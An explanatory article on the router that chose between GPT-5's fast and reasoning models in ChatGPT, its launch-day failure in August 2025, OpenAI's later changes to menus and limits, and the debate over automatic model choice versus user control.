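# GPT-5's model router and its failure at launch

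## How GPT-5's router was meant to work

GPT-5 is a family of AI language models that OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a fast GPT-5 model answered most messages, a slower reasoning model handled the harder ones, and a router chose between them for each message. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also called the router an "autoswitcher". The router broke down for part of launch day, and a dispute followed over whether a company should choose the model for its users.

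### Reasoning models and the old menu

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary chat model such as GPT-4o begins its answer at once, while a reasoning model first generates what OpenAI calls reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the model uses these tokens to break down the prompt and consider several approaches to a reply.

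The extra text takes time to generate, and each token of it costs as much as a token of the answer. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, has a worked case: a model that spends 3,000 reasoning tokens on a 300-token answer runs up a bill for about 3,300. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) put the price at $10 per million output tokens, so that answer would cost about 3.3 cents, against 0.3 cents without the reasoning. Developers paid the same rate per token for ChatGPT's fast model, so the elevenfold difference comes entirely from the extra tokens. (List prices are not OpenAI's own running costs, but they point the same way.)

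Before GPT-5, paying subscribers chose between the two kinds of model by hand, in a menu called the model picker. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini as the models that GPT-5 replaced, and PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI's GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users* adds GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini-high and o3-pro. The names were little help in choosing, since GPT-4o and o4-mini look similar but only o4-mini is a reasoning model. Users also couldn't simply pick the best model. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* told developers that neither kind was better, and that the two excelled at different tasks and needed different prompts.

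In a February 2025 post, Altman wrote, "We hate the model picker as much as you do," and said that OpenAI wanted to "return to magic unified intelligence" (Fortune, 2025).

### From message to answer

The router sends each user message to either gpt-5-main, the fast model, or gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model. It chooses based on four signals: the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and any explicit statement of intent. The model names come from the system card, the technical document in which OpenAI describes GPT-5's models and safety tests. Because the router chooses again for each message, a single conversation can move back and forth between models.

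OpenAI gave an example for only one of the four signals, intent, which a user might express by writing "think hard about this". The meaning of the other three is partly guesswork. Conversation type may separate small talk from tasks such as debugging, and tool needs probably cover messages that call for a web search or running code. Complexity is harder to judge because the router has to estimate it before any model has tried to answer.

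Intent is also the only signal that users can control deliberately. In the launch post, OpenAI told paid users that they could type a phrase like this "to ensure reasoning is used", or select GPT-5 Thinking in the reduced model picker. By that description the phrase works as a command, but the system card lists it as one of several inputs. OpenAI did not explain how to reconcile the two descriptions.

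Usage limits also affected which model answered a message. Once a user reached the limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* lists the launch limits as 10 messages every five hours on the Free plan and 80 every three hours on Plus, with GPT-5 mini answering after that. Choosing GPT-5 Thinking manually had a separate limit of one message a day on Free and 200 a week on Plus, after which the option became unavailable. Pro subscribers had no fixed limit on either.

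In the system card, OpenAI paired each new model with the older one it succeeded:

| Previous model | GPT-5 successor | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Fast model |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | Fast model's stand-in at the limit |
| OpenAI o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model |
| OpenAI o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Reasoning model's stand-in at the limit |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest and fastest reasoning model, for developers |
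| OpenAI o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with additional parallel computation |

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the model line, argues that presenting GPT-5 this way deliberately makes it unclear what counts as a model. OpenAI ran its launch evaluations at high reasoning effort, a setting at which the model does a lot of computation before it answers, and noted that this was the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. In practice, a user whose message went to the fast model was also using "GPT-5", but those scores did not describe the model that answered.

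In both the launch post and the system card, OpenAI said it planned to integrate the parts into a single model "in the near future", but it gave neither a date nor a design. Such a model would presumably determine how long to reason without a separate router. By the time of GPT-6, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* again explained how to choose a model and a thinking level.

OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, did not include the router, so developers who wanted routing had to build it themselves. OpenAI sold them the reasoning model directly in three sizes, with reasoning effort set to minimal, low, medium or high. It offered ChatGPT's fast model separately as gpt-5-chat-latest.

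### How much depends on the choice

The effort setting allowed outsiders to measure how much reasoning improves GPT-5's performance. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-5 through its Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills. The model scored 68 at high effort, 67 at medium, 64 at low and 44 at minimal, the last of which is close to the older GPT-4.1's score. Token use varied 23-fold across the settings. The step from minimal to low effort accounted for 20 of the 24 points gained, and it is the most relevant step for a router that mostly decides whether to use reasoning at all.

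Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, commented that someone who asks "GPT-5" a question sometimes gets the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst (reposted in Willison, 2025). The 24-point gap is only a proxy for the one ChatGPT's users faced, because it was measured using the reasoning model offered to developers, at its lowest setting. OpenAI stated that this is a different model from the fast one in ChatGPT, so the true gap may be larger or smaller.

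OpenAI's figures on factual errors are closer to everyday use, since the prompts resembled real ChatGPT traffic and the models could search the web. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and that with reasoning they were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. Because the first figure is relative to GPT-4o and the second to o3, the difference between them does not measure the benefit of reasoning.

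The benefit of more reasoning effort also depends heavily on the task, which is why routing is useful. OpenAI found that raising effort above the low setting improved scores only a little on relatively simple retrieval from long documents, but by several percentage points on a test of reasoning about charts.

### The threshold rule

Researchers who study routing mostly agree on the form of the decision. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, state it for a pair of models, one premium and one cheap. In this case the rule is to use the reasoning model when

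predicted quality (reasoning) − predicted quality (fast) > w × [cost (reasoning) − cost (fast)]

The weight *w* converts cost into units of quality, and whoever runs the router sets it. The cost can also include delay. If the cost difference is fixed at one unit, the router should choose the reasoning model when the predicted gain in quality exceeds *w*. Suppose *w* is 0.1. If the fast model would get a question right 95% of the time and the reasoning model 98%, the gain is 0.03, so the fast model should answer. If the figures are 40% and 80%, the gain is 0.4, so the reasoning model should answer.

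*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for any number of models, with the router picking the one that has the highest predicted accuracy minus weighted cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes such thresholds as estimates of a cutoff in marginal quality per dollar.

The rule compares gain, which is different from difficulty. Both models succeed on easy questions and fail on hopeless ones, so extra reasoning helps most on questions in between. Wang and colleagues checked this on benchmark questions with a router that could send only a fifth of them to the expensive model. Sending those between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave accuracy 6.3 percentage points higher than sending the hardest fifth. They nonetheless think that users would want the stronger model to attempt the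 hardest questions, and would pick it themselves if they knew that a weaker one had answered. Even a router that follows the standard rule perfectly can disappoint such users.

The threshold sets the router's decision boundary, which separates messages sent to the reasoning model from those sent to the fast one. Because the router relies on predictions, it sends some messages to the wrong model. If a hard question goes to the fast model, the answer is likely to be shallow or wrong. Sending an easy question to the reasoning model probably produces a fine answer, but it wastes the user's time and the company's computing power.

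Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a hypothetical set of 100 messages, 20 need the reasoning model. With a high threshold, the router might send 15 messages to that model, 12 of which need it. Eight hard messages then get fast answers, and three easy ones get slow answers. With a lower threshold, the router might send 45 messages, including 18 of the hard ones. Only two hard messages then get fast answers, but 27 easy ones get slow answers. *IntroLM* (2026) evaluates routers by varying the threshold and tracking reliability against the share of calls to the large model and the total delay.

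Better predictions can reduce both errors at once, which moving the line cannot, but they seem hard to make. Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers, not including ChatGPT's, in 14 settings. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. When they built their own predictor of difficulty, ten times more training data did not improve it on unfamiliar kinds of question. This suggested to them that there is a limit to how well difficulty can be predicted from the question alone. Their evidence comes from single benchmark questions in English. ChatGPT's router may do better because it can also use the conversation and learn from a large amount of user behavior.

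The best route also depends on whether the router weighs the provider's interests or the user's. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a provider that has a standard and a reasoning model, and cites GPT-5 as an example of the practice. The user pays a flat subscription, so the only drawback of sending another message is the delay. The provider pays for computation and risks losing revenue if the user gives up. When the two rank the models differently, the route that is best for the provider is not best for the user.

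OpenAI has not published the architecture or threshold of ChatGPT's router, and none of this research describes how that router works internally. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an account of the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture among the undisclosed details. The threshold rule is the standard way to think about such a system, but OpenAI may use something more elaborate.

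### What the router can learn from

According to the system card, OpenAI keeps training the router on signals from actual use. Among them are users' switches from one model to another, how often people prefer one response over another, and whether answers prove correct when someone checks them.

A switch is informative because it takes the user some effort. When someone gets a fast answer and then selects GPT-5 Thinking, the router has probably misjudged a hard question. But switches reveal only the failures that users notice, and a confident wrong answer may not prompt one. They also come from an unrepresentative group, since Free users could manually select GPT-5 Thinking for only one message a day at launch. When a user doesn't switch, there is only one model's answer, so the router can't compare it with what the other would have written. Mahmood points to related evidence that a provider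 could use, such as follow-up prompts and explicit negative feedback, though a follow-up may equally mean that the user found the first answer interesting.

Preference rates record which of two responses people like better. This data is inexpensive to collect and covers open-ended requests that have no answer key. According to Zhang and colleagues, RouteLLM, a 2024 router by Ong and colleagues, relied mainly on votes that internet users cast on the comparison site LMArena. But people can prefer an incorrect response to a correct one. Zhang and colleagues treat the difference between preference and correctness as a bias that varies from question to question, and they show that pooling preference data with expert labels does not remove it, however large the sample. A router trained only on preferences could choose the fast model wherever its answers read well, even if they were wrong.

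Measured correctness avoids that problem when someone can check the answer. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, checking shows whether reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one. Much of what people ask ChatGPT has no such solution, and expert grading is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues give the example of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with carefully designed grading, which has only 5,000 entries. They also warn that keeping only questions with clear answers produces a sample unlike the questions people ask day to day. OpenAI has not explained how it measures correctness for the router, or how much weight it gives correctness relative to the other two signals.

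## What broke on launch day and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI began gradually releasing GPT-5 to Free, Plus, Pro and the workplace plan Team on Thursday, August 7. At one point that day, Altman posted that GPT-5 had reached 20% of paid users, and BGR's reporter, a Plus subscriber, had it on a phone but not yet on the web. Free and Plus users lost the older models as soon as they got GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had given no notice period.

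Complaints started almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users on Reddit's ChatGPT forum whose workflows had broken, or who suspected that ChatGPT was sending all their questions to cheaper models. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reports further complaints about short replies, a lack of personality and usage limits that users reached too quickly.

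Some complaints were about simple math errors. The news site VentureBeat reported that one user found GPT-5 had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79). The data scientist Colin Fraser posted screenshots of GPT-5 answering incorrectly when asked whether 8.888 repeating equals 9 (it equals 80/9, or about 8.89).

### What Altman disclosed

Altman responded on Reddit and X on Friday, August 8. On Reddit, where he and his colleagues were taking questions, he wrote that "we had a sev" the day before, as quoted in TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. "Sev", short for severity, is an engineering term for a service incident serious enough to need an urgent response. On X, he wrote that "the autoswitcher broke", in a post that Willison copied in full. In both posts, he said the autoswitcher was out of commission "for a chunk of the day", and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He promised that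 it would seem smarter from that day on.

Altman did not explain what caused the fault, when it began and ended, what share of users it affected, or which model answered while the router was down. It was probably the fast model, since GPT-5 would seem dumber if hard questions stopped reaching the reasoning model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* interprets his posts that way. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* says the autoswitcher was down for "much of launch day", which goes slightly beyond what Altman said.

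OpenAI posted notices about GPT-5 errors on August 7 and 8, but neither mentions the autoswitcher. IsDown's copy of the first, *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025), lists an incident of about six hours. The second, *Users encountering rate limit or model not found errors in GPT 5* (2025), covers a problem that took about four hours to resolve. Errors usually mean that requests failed outright, whereas a broken router would more likely produce answers that looked normal but were worse. The August 7 incident may have had the same cause as the router fault, but no public evidence connects them.

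During the outage, paid users could select GPT-5 Thinking by hand, which presumably bypassed the router. Typing "think hard" may not have helped, because it relied on the router. But users had no particular reason to try either, since Altman didn't disclose the fault until the next day.

### Why a modest loss can look like a collapse

An invented example shows what such a fault might do. Suppose users ask 100 questions, 20 of them hard. The fast model correctly answers 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, while the reasoning model correctly answers 95% and 85%. A working but imperfect router sends 16 hard questions and 8 easy ones to the reasoning model. During an outage, every question goes to the fast model.

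| Expected right answers | Router working | Fast model only |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easy questions | 72.4 | 72 |
| 20 hard questions | 15.2 | 8 |
| All 100 questions | 87.6 | 80 |

With the router working, GPT-5 answers 16 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.40 = 15.2 of the 20 hard questions correctly. Without it, GPT-5 gets 20 × 0.40 = 8 right. Hard questions account for 7.2 of the 7.6 correct answers lost per 100 questions. Someone who asks only easy questions would barely notice the outage, but accuracy falls from 76% to 40% for someone who asks only hard ones, and these users are probably the most likely to post about it.

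The comparison is even worse for a subscriber who used to pick o3 for every hard question. If o3 was about as good as the new reasoning model, that person was used to getting 85% right, so the default setting would have been a step down even with the router working.

### How much the outage explains

The outage could plausibly have caused bad answers to hard questions in ChatGPT on August 7 for people who already had GPT-5. Because OpenAI released the model gradually, that group was smaller than one might infer from the uproar. More than 24 hours after the launch, 9to5Mac's reporter had GPT-5 on an iPhone but still had GPT-4o on the Mac and the web. Anyone who first received GPT-5 after the repair never used the broken router.

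The router's failure could not have affected developers who used the API, because the API has no router, but they complained too. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that developers saw degraded performance. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, collected dozens of early reactions, including one from Edwin Hayward, who found programming through the API "like a lottery" because the model sometimes answered like a genius and sometimes could barely follow the code. ChatGPT users tended to blame the router for this kind of inconsistency. Hayward's experience suggests that inconsistent answers are weak evidence of misrouting, since he got them without a router.

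The timing of the complaints also counts against the outage as a full explanation. If the fault had been the main problem, the criticism of GPT-5's quality should have faded once OpenAI fixed it. But The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), updated on August 9, found users still split on whether the standard GPT-5 chat model was better than GPT-4o. (Some people were no doubt repeating screenshots from the first day.)

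A misplaced decision boundary explains the continuing trouble better. Altman largely conceded this on August 8, when he announced changes to the boundary as well as the repair. Mollick, whom VentureBeat describes as a beta tester for OpenAI, found that GPT-5 treated one hard problem as easy about two-thirds of the time. He had early access, so he probably saw this before the router broke. In the invented example, if the router treated two-thirds of the hard questions as easy, the system would get 55% of the hard questions right, which is closer to the outage's 40% than to the better router's 76%. One problem is too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but it shows that a router could run normally and still cause many of the same bad answers.

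Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users* noted at launch that full reasoning would reach free users only slowly, which gave them a further reason to see little of it. The fast model may also have been a letdown. Axios judged it much less of an advance than the reasoning model, and thezvi thought GPT-5's baseline was not noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o in typical use. If so, people who had only used GPT-4o would have noticed little change in ability during the outage. The drop would have been clearest to people who had been choosing o3.

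Some of the most widely shared errors are weak evidence for any of these causes. thezvi observed that Fraser was looking for questions that would make the model seem as stupid as possible. Language models are known to stumble on such puzzles. Expectations also affected the reaction. William Falcon, the chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was "not noticeably better", unlike earlier ones. This explains the disappointment, but not the reports that GPT-5 failed at tasks older models had handled.

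Other complaints had nothing to do with routing. OpenAI later acknowledged in its *ChatGPT release notes* that users had found GPT-5 "too reserved and professional". Fixing the router would not change the model's tone or bring back a withdrawn model. Short replies are harder to classify because they could come from the new style or from the fast model answering questions that needed more work.

Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose lab studies routing, offered Goldman a different explanation. He believes the router sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models and introduced subtle contradictions when it combined their answers. Jiaxuan You said he could not confirm this. His explanation also fits poorly with OpenAI's description, in which the router picks one model for each message. Switching models between messages could produce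 similar contradictions without splitting a query.

The outage's share is hard to estimate more exactly because, at first, users could not easily see which model had answered them. Reviewers had the same difficulty, and thezvi complained that it was often unclear whether a reaction concerned the fast model, the reasoning model or the router. OpenAI could presumably have compared its logs from before and after the repair, but it published no such comparison.

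### Which promises OpenAI kept

In the X post of August 8, Altman promised to adjust the decision boundary, show more clearly which model was answering, make it easier to turn on reasoning manually, and double the rate limits for Plus users. He also said the rollout was taking longer than planned, in part because API traffic had roughly doubled in 24 hours. OpenAI finished the rollout to Free, Plus, Pro and Team users by August 9, according to The Decoder.

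The change to the decision boundary is the hardest promise to check. Altman described it as "some interventions" that should help users get the right model more often. He didn't say whether OpenAI had lowered the threshold for reasoning, retrained the router or done something else, and OpenAI recorded no such change in its August release notes. The router may well have improved, but outsiders had only their own impressions to judge by. They also couldn't easily separate the effects of the repair, the new boundary and the new menu, which all arrived within days of each other.

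OpenAI kept its promise to show which model was answering, but only in a minimal form. In an August 9 post, which thezvi reproduced, it told users they could hover over the "Regen" menu, which generates a new answer, to see which model had run. Users could see this only after the model had answered, and only if they knew where to look. The next day Altman said that an interface change would "shortly" indicate which model was working, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* (2025). OpenAI's release notes for the rest of August list no such change.

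OpenAI took two steps to make reasoning easier to select manually. On August 9, it moved GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro into the main model picker. A Pro subscriber quoted by thezvi had complained of having to open a submenu to reach them. On August 12, OpenAI replaced the choice between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking with three settings called Auto, Fast and Thinking. Auto let the router decide. Fast was the main change, because users could already choose reasoning but had no setting to rule it out. OpenAI still expected most people to want Auto.

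OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for Plus subscribers within days of the launch, and on August 12 it put the model back in the picker by default for all paid users. They could add o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 through a switch in the settings. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) describes a Plus account with eight options: Auto, Fast, Thinking mini, Thinking and the four older models. Five days earlier, OpenAI had cut the menu to two options. The article concluded that OpenAI's vision of a single model that decides when to reason wasn't working as intended.

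On August 14, Altman and other executives had dinner with reporters in San Francisco. "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," he told them, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. He mainly regretted withdrawing older models so abruptly. He defended the router, saying that many users "really do love the model switcher", as quoted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. About an hour before the dinner, OpenAI had released an update to make GPT-5 warmer, which its release notes date August 15. The update added small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and OpenAI reported that its internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

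OpenAI added another manual control on September 17. Because some users had found Thinking too slow, those on Plus, Business and Pro who selected it could set how long the model thought. The new default, Standard, gave the model less time than the previous default for Plus, which OpenAI renamed Extended. Plus subscribers who wanted the same amount of reasoning as before had to select Extended.

### The Plus limits before and after

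News reports gave conflicting figures for the Plus message limits, partly because OpenAI changed them more than once within a week. BGR took the launch figure of 80 messages every three hours from OpenAI's support document on August 7, and Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* (2025) gave the same number a day later. The Decoder reported 100, which is inconsistent with BGR's description of the later limit of 160 as a doubling.

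| Date in 2025 | GPT-5 messages | GPT-5 Thinking, selected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | 80 every 3 hours | 200 a week |
| Weekend of August 9 | 160 every 3 hours | 200 a week, with an increase announced on August 10 |
| August 12 | 160 every 3 hours | 3,000 a week, then GPT-5 Thinking mini |

The middle row shows why PYMNTS could pair the doubled limit of 160 with the old one of 200. Altman announced the figure of 3,000 on Sunday, August 10, and OpenAI added it to the release notes on Tuesday. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had at first offered the doubled limits only "through the weekend". They lasted much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page for a model released in 2026, still lists a limit of 160 messages every three hours for Plus.

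The launch limit on manual reasoning had angered subscribers more than the general one. Neowin incorrectly wrote that they previously had unlimited use of o3 and o4-mini. TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT Plus a massive boost* gives the earlier limits as 100 messages a week with o3, 300 a day with o4-mini and 100 a day with o4-mini-high. Together, these allowed 100 + 7 × 300 + 7 × 100 = 2,900 reasoning messages a week. The launch limit of 200 a week was twice the old allowance for o3, the strongest of the three, but about 7% of the total. The new limit of 3,000 a week is just above that total, which fits Altman's promise on August 10 that limits for every class of model would soon exceed those from before GPT-5.

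Messages that the router sent to the reasoning model never counted toward the weekly limit. At launch, a Plus subscriber who wanted a lot of reasoning therefore had to get most of it through the router, which made both the outage and the misplaced boundary more harmful. After the limit rose to 3,000 messages a week, that subscriber could choose Thinking every time.

Free users got no such alternative. Altman said OpenAI would use its scarce computing power first for paying ChatGPT users, then for existing API customers, and only then to improve the free service. BGR found that the August 12 update did not raise GPT-5 limits for Free accounts. Free users could manually select Thinking for one message a day, but otherwise still depended on the router.

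## The case for automatic choice and the case for user control

The underlying issue in the arguments over menus and message limits was who should control how much computation a question gets. OpenAI wanted a router to set the amount automatically. Many subscribers wanted to set it themselves, or at least to see what the router had done. Others expected that a single model with adjustable effort would make choosing between models unnecessary.

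### Choosing for people who never open the menu

Altman told reporters before the launch that the old model picker was a "very confusing mess", according to Goldman. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, defended automatic choice more fully the week after the launch in Heath's interview for The Verge, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. He said that users were "coming for a product, not a set of models", and that working out which model suits which question was "really cognitively overwhelming" for the average user. He also said that people had repeatedly asked OpenAI to make the choice for them.

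The Verge's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* reported that the vast majority of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users only used the default model. The picker gave these users little practical freedom, since they got GPT-4o for everything, including questions that o3 would have answered better. Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *GPT-5 it just does stuff*, called model selection one of the two main problems with how people use AI, and thought that automating it would help most people. Because users who stay on the default never open the menu, improving it wouldn't help them, but a router can give them reasoning without their asking for it.

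Technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) saw the change as a normal step for a maturing product, whose maker simplifies it and removes access to "the nuts and bolts" that the earliest users still like to adjust. The maker can maintain that complexity, as with Windows, or hide it, as with the Mac. Turley also cited the Mac but stressed that its users can still change almost anything in the settings. He wanted ChatGPT to be simple for "the 90 percent" and to offer the full list of models to everyone else.

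According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the business writer Ben Thompson wanted OpenAI to pick the model silently and give people what they need rather than what they say they want, even if this hurt a few power users. Mowshowitz's summary may be ungenerous, since he called Thompson's wider advice to OpenAI, to drop its API and build an advertising business, a "cartoon supervillain" approach. But he conceded that Thompson might be right about the default, and he worried that a long menu would leave people unsure whether they had picked the right model.

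The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* objected that complexity can only be shifted, not eliminated. When the router fails, the user has to make up for it, which may be harder than choosing a model in the first place. After a bad answer from "GPT-5", the user first has to find out whether the model can't do the task or the router chose badly, whereas someone who had chosen o3 knew that o3 had failed.

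### What engineers and businesses gain from routing

Jiaxuan You told Goldman that routing was here to stay. He said that chips are running short of memory, so the next model can't be ten times bigger. He also said that static facts stay accurate for years, so a provider could send some questions to older models and keep getting value from the money it spent training them. (OpenAI did the opposite at the GPT-5 launch, withdrawing its older models from ChatGPT.) His third argument, that the performance of single models was reaching a plateau, has held up poorly. OpenAI reported in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.6 Luna, a model built for speed, made factual errors in about 62% fewer of its answers to financial, medical and legal prompts than GPT-5.5 Instant did.

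Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, gave Goldman a reason for using several models that doesn't depend on a plateau. He said it is hard to build one model that is best at everything. With several models, a company can upgrade one without disturbing the others, and it avoids the cost of retraining a giant one. The drawback for users is that a company can replace a model, and so change the answers they get, without telling them.

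How much of this benefit people get depends on the quality of the router. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) cites LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark which found that models have complementary strengths but that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Wang and colleagues' tests of commercial routers had similar results.

The research firm SemiAnalysis made the commercial case for the router in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* (Doug, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The firm wrote that power users were right to be disappointed, because the release was for free users. It argued that the router lowers the cost of serving these users by sending some questions to mini models, and gives many of them their first experience of a reasoning model. The router could later also take into account a question's commercial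 value. "Why is the sky blue?" would go to a mini model and cost about as much as a web search. For someone looking for a drunk-driving lawyer, ChatGPT might spend $50 of computation to research and contact local firms, and OpenAI would take a fee from the sale.

This was speculation about OpenAI's plans, and the article conceded that such a service was far off. It would also change the router's purpose. Suppose reasoning would improve the answers to a homework question and a lawyer question equally, by 0.05, and the threshold *w* is 0.1. Under the ordinary rule, both go to the fast model. If the provider adds 0.1 for the revenue it expects from the lawyer question, and nothing for the homework question, only the lawyer question gets reasoning. Turley told Heath that OpenAI's business model was simply a free product with a paid subscription, and that there was "no other angle".

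### Why users want to see the choice

Mollick also made one of the clearest cases against leaving everything to the router. He found GPT-5 "somewhat arbitrary" about which problems were hard. When he asked for code to draw an otter using a laptop on a plane, the system usually answered at once with a poor picture, but sometimes it reasoned for six or seven seconds and drew a much better one. When he selected GPT-5 Thinking and encouraged it to think hard, it took a good 30 seconds and added animations. All these pictures came from "GPT-5", but in a later post, quoted in lennxa's *Mass intelligence*, Mollick wrote that "GPT-5 is actually two things", a family of quite different models and the tool that picks among them.

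The shared name also makes OpenAI's benchmark scores hard to interpret. In the launch post, OpenAI reported 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI disclosed in a note that it measured these scores at high effort, the upper bound for ChatGPT users. But users who read the note still couldn't tell how far below that bound an ordinary answer would fall, and even subscribers who selected GPT-5 Thinking couldn't control its thinking time until September.

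Schmalbach argues that knowing the model's name is not enough, because two answers from the same named model can differ if one had more reasoning effort, a web search or a newer version behind the same label. Someone who wants to reproduce a benchmark run, or find out why a support system gave a customer the wrong policy, needs to know these details. He proposes a "route receipt", a short record attached to each answer that would show which model the user requested, which one ran, how much reasoning effort it used, and whether a fallback took over. It would not expose the router's code or the model's hidden reasoning. He checked the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving systems in April 2026 and found that several offered parts of such a record but none offered a complete one. He expects most casual users to ignore receipts, which would mainly serve developers and auditors. A provider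 could issue them and still choose every model itself.

Experienced users wanted control as well as information. In one reaction that Zvi Mowshowitz collected, a user called Shako liked having o3 for coding and GPT-4.5 for analyzing Lana Del Rey songs, and didn't want the same model for both. Another user, internetperson, called the router "a total mistake" that only meant having to pick Thinking for everything. Eleanor Berger thought the thinking model was excellent and the non-thinking one "weirdly bad". Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-5 Thinking didn't answer quickly when it should, because OpenAI had left that decision to the router, so users had to think about every choice when previously they could simply use o3. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he planned to use Thinking by default because it had a button for getting an early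 answer.

Mowshowitz thought the router helped people who had never known about the menu. Users still had to choose, though, partly because the router was only okay at its job. It also never sent anyone to Deep Research or Agent Mode, ChatGPT's tools for long investigations and for carrying out tasks, and it couldn't send them to Claude or Gemini. He thought the router should switch to reasoning much sooner for him than for most users, which suggests a compromise in which it learns a separate threshold for each person. He later judged Auto a poor product for anyone not on the free tier.

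These reactions came from people who follow AI closely and post about it, and they don't show that experienced users choose models well. Casey Newton of Platformer wanted AI companies to offer more control, but he accepted that some of these users were surely using more reasoning than they needed. He thought showing which model had answered could correct this, since someone who saw the fast model handle a complex question well might use it next time.

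### The incentive to use the cheaper model

Newton wanted users to have control mainly because he saw no reason to trust OpenAI or its competitors to choose for them. He expected the companies to push people toward the cheapest option whenever they could. Doug and colleagues, who admired the router, also listed lower costs among its purposes.

Heath asked Turley why OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o all at once, and whether cost was a reason. Turley answered that "it definitely wasn't a cost thing" and that the aim was simplicity. That answer doesn't cover where OpenAI sets the router's threshold, and a company that builds a router for simplicity can still feel pressure to save money with it later.

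Mahmood's game-theory model shows when that pressure would hurt users. If a task is valuable enough that the user will keep trying until it succeeds, the provider wants the lowest expected cost per solved task, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. The user, on a flat subscription, wants the lowest expected time per solved task. Some invented numbers show how the two can differ:

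| | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| Time for one attempt | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Chance of success | 40% | 90% |
| Expected cost per solved task | 2.5 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Expected time per solved task | 25 seconds | 22 seconds |

Here the provider prefers the fast model and the user prefers the reasoning model. If an attempt with the reasoning model cost 2 cents instead of 3, its cost per solved task would fall to 2.2 cents and both would prefer it. So Newton's claim is too strong as a general rule, because a cheap model that keeps failing can cost the provider more than an expensive one that succeeds, at least if users keep trying.

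Mahmood finds that a provider can save money by deliberately slowing its models down so that users abandon their tasks, if it loses less when a user gives up than it would spend on solving the task. He suggests that users could prevent this by canceling their subscriptions, that providers could offer guarantees, or that users could opt out of routing by selecting models themselves. He assumes that users know the routing policy, which he admits they usually don't, and he includes no data on OpenAI's costs. His analysis shows that this conflict of interest is possible, but not that OpenAI has acted on it.

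### One model with adjustable effort

A single model that can reason for longer or shorter periods would remove the switch between models. OpenAI had promised at launch to move in this direction. Aiden Chaoyang He, a cofounder of the AI company TensorOpera, told Goldman that development would "spiral" between combining specialized models through routing and trying to consolidate them into one, depending on engineering costs, limits on computing power and energy, and business pressures.

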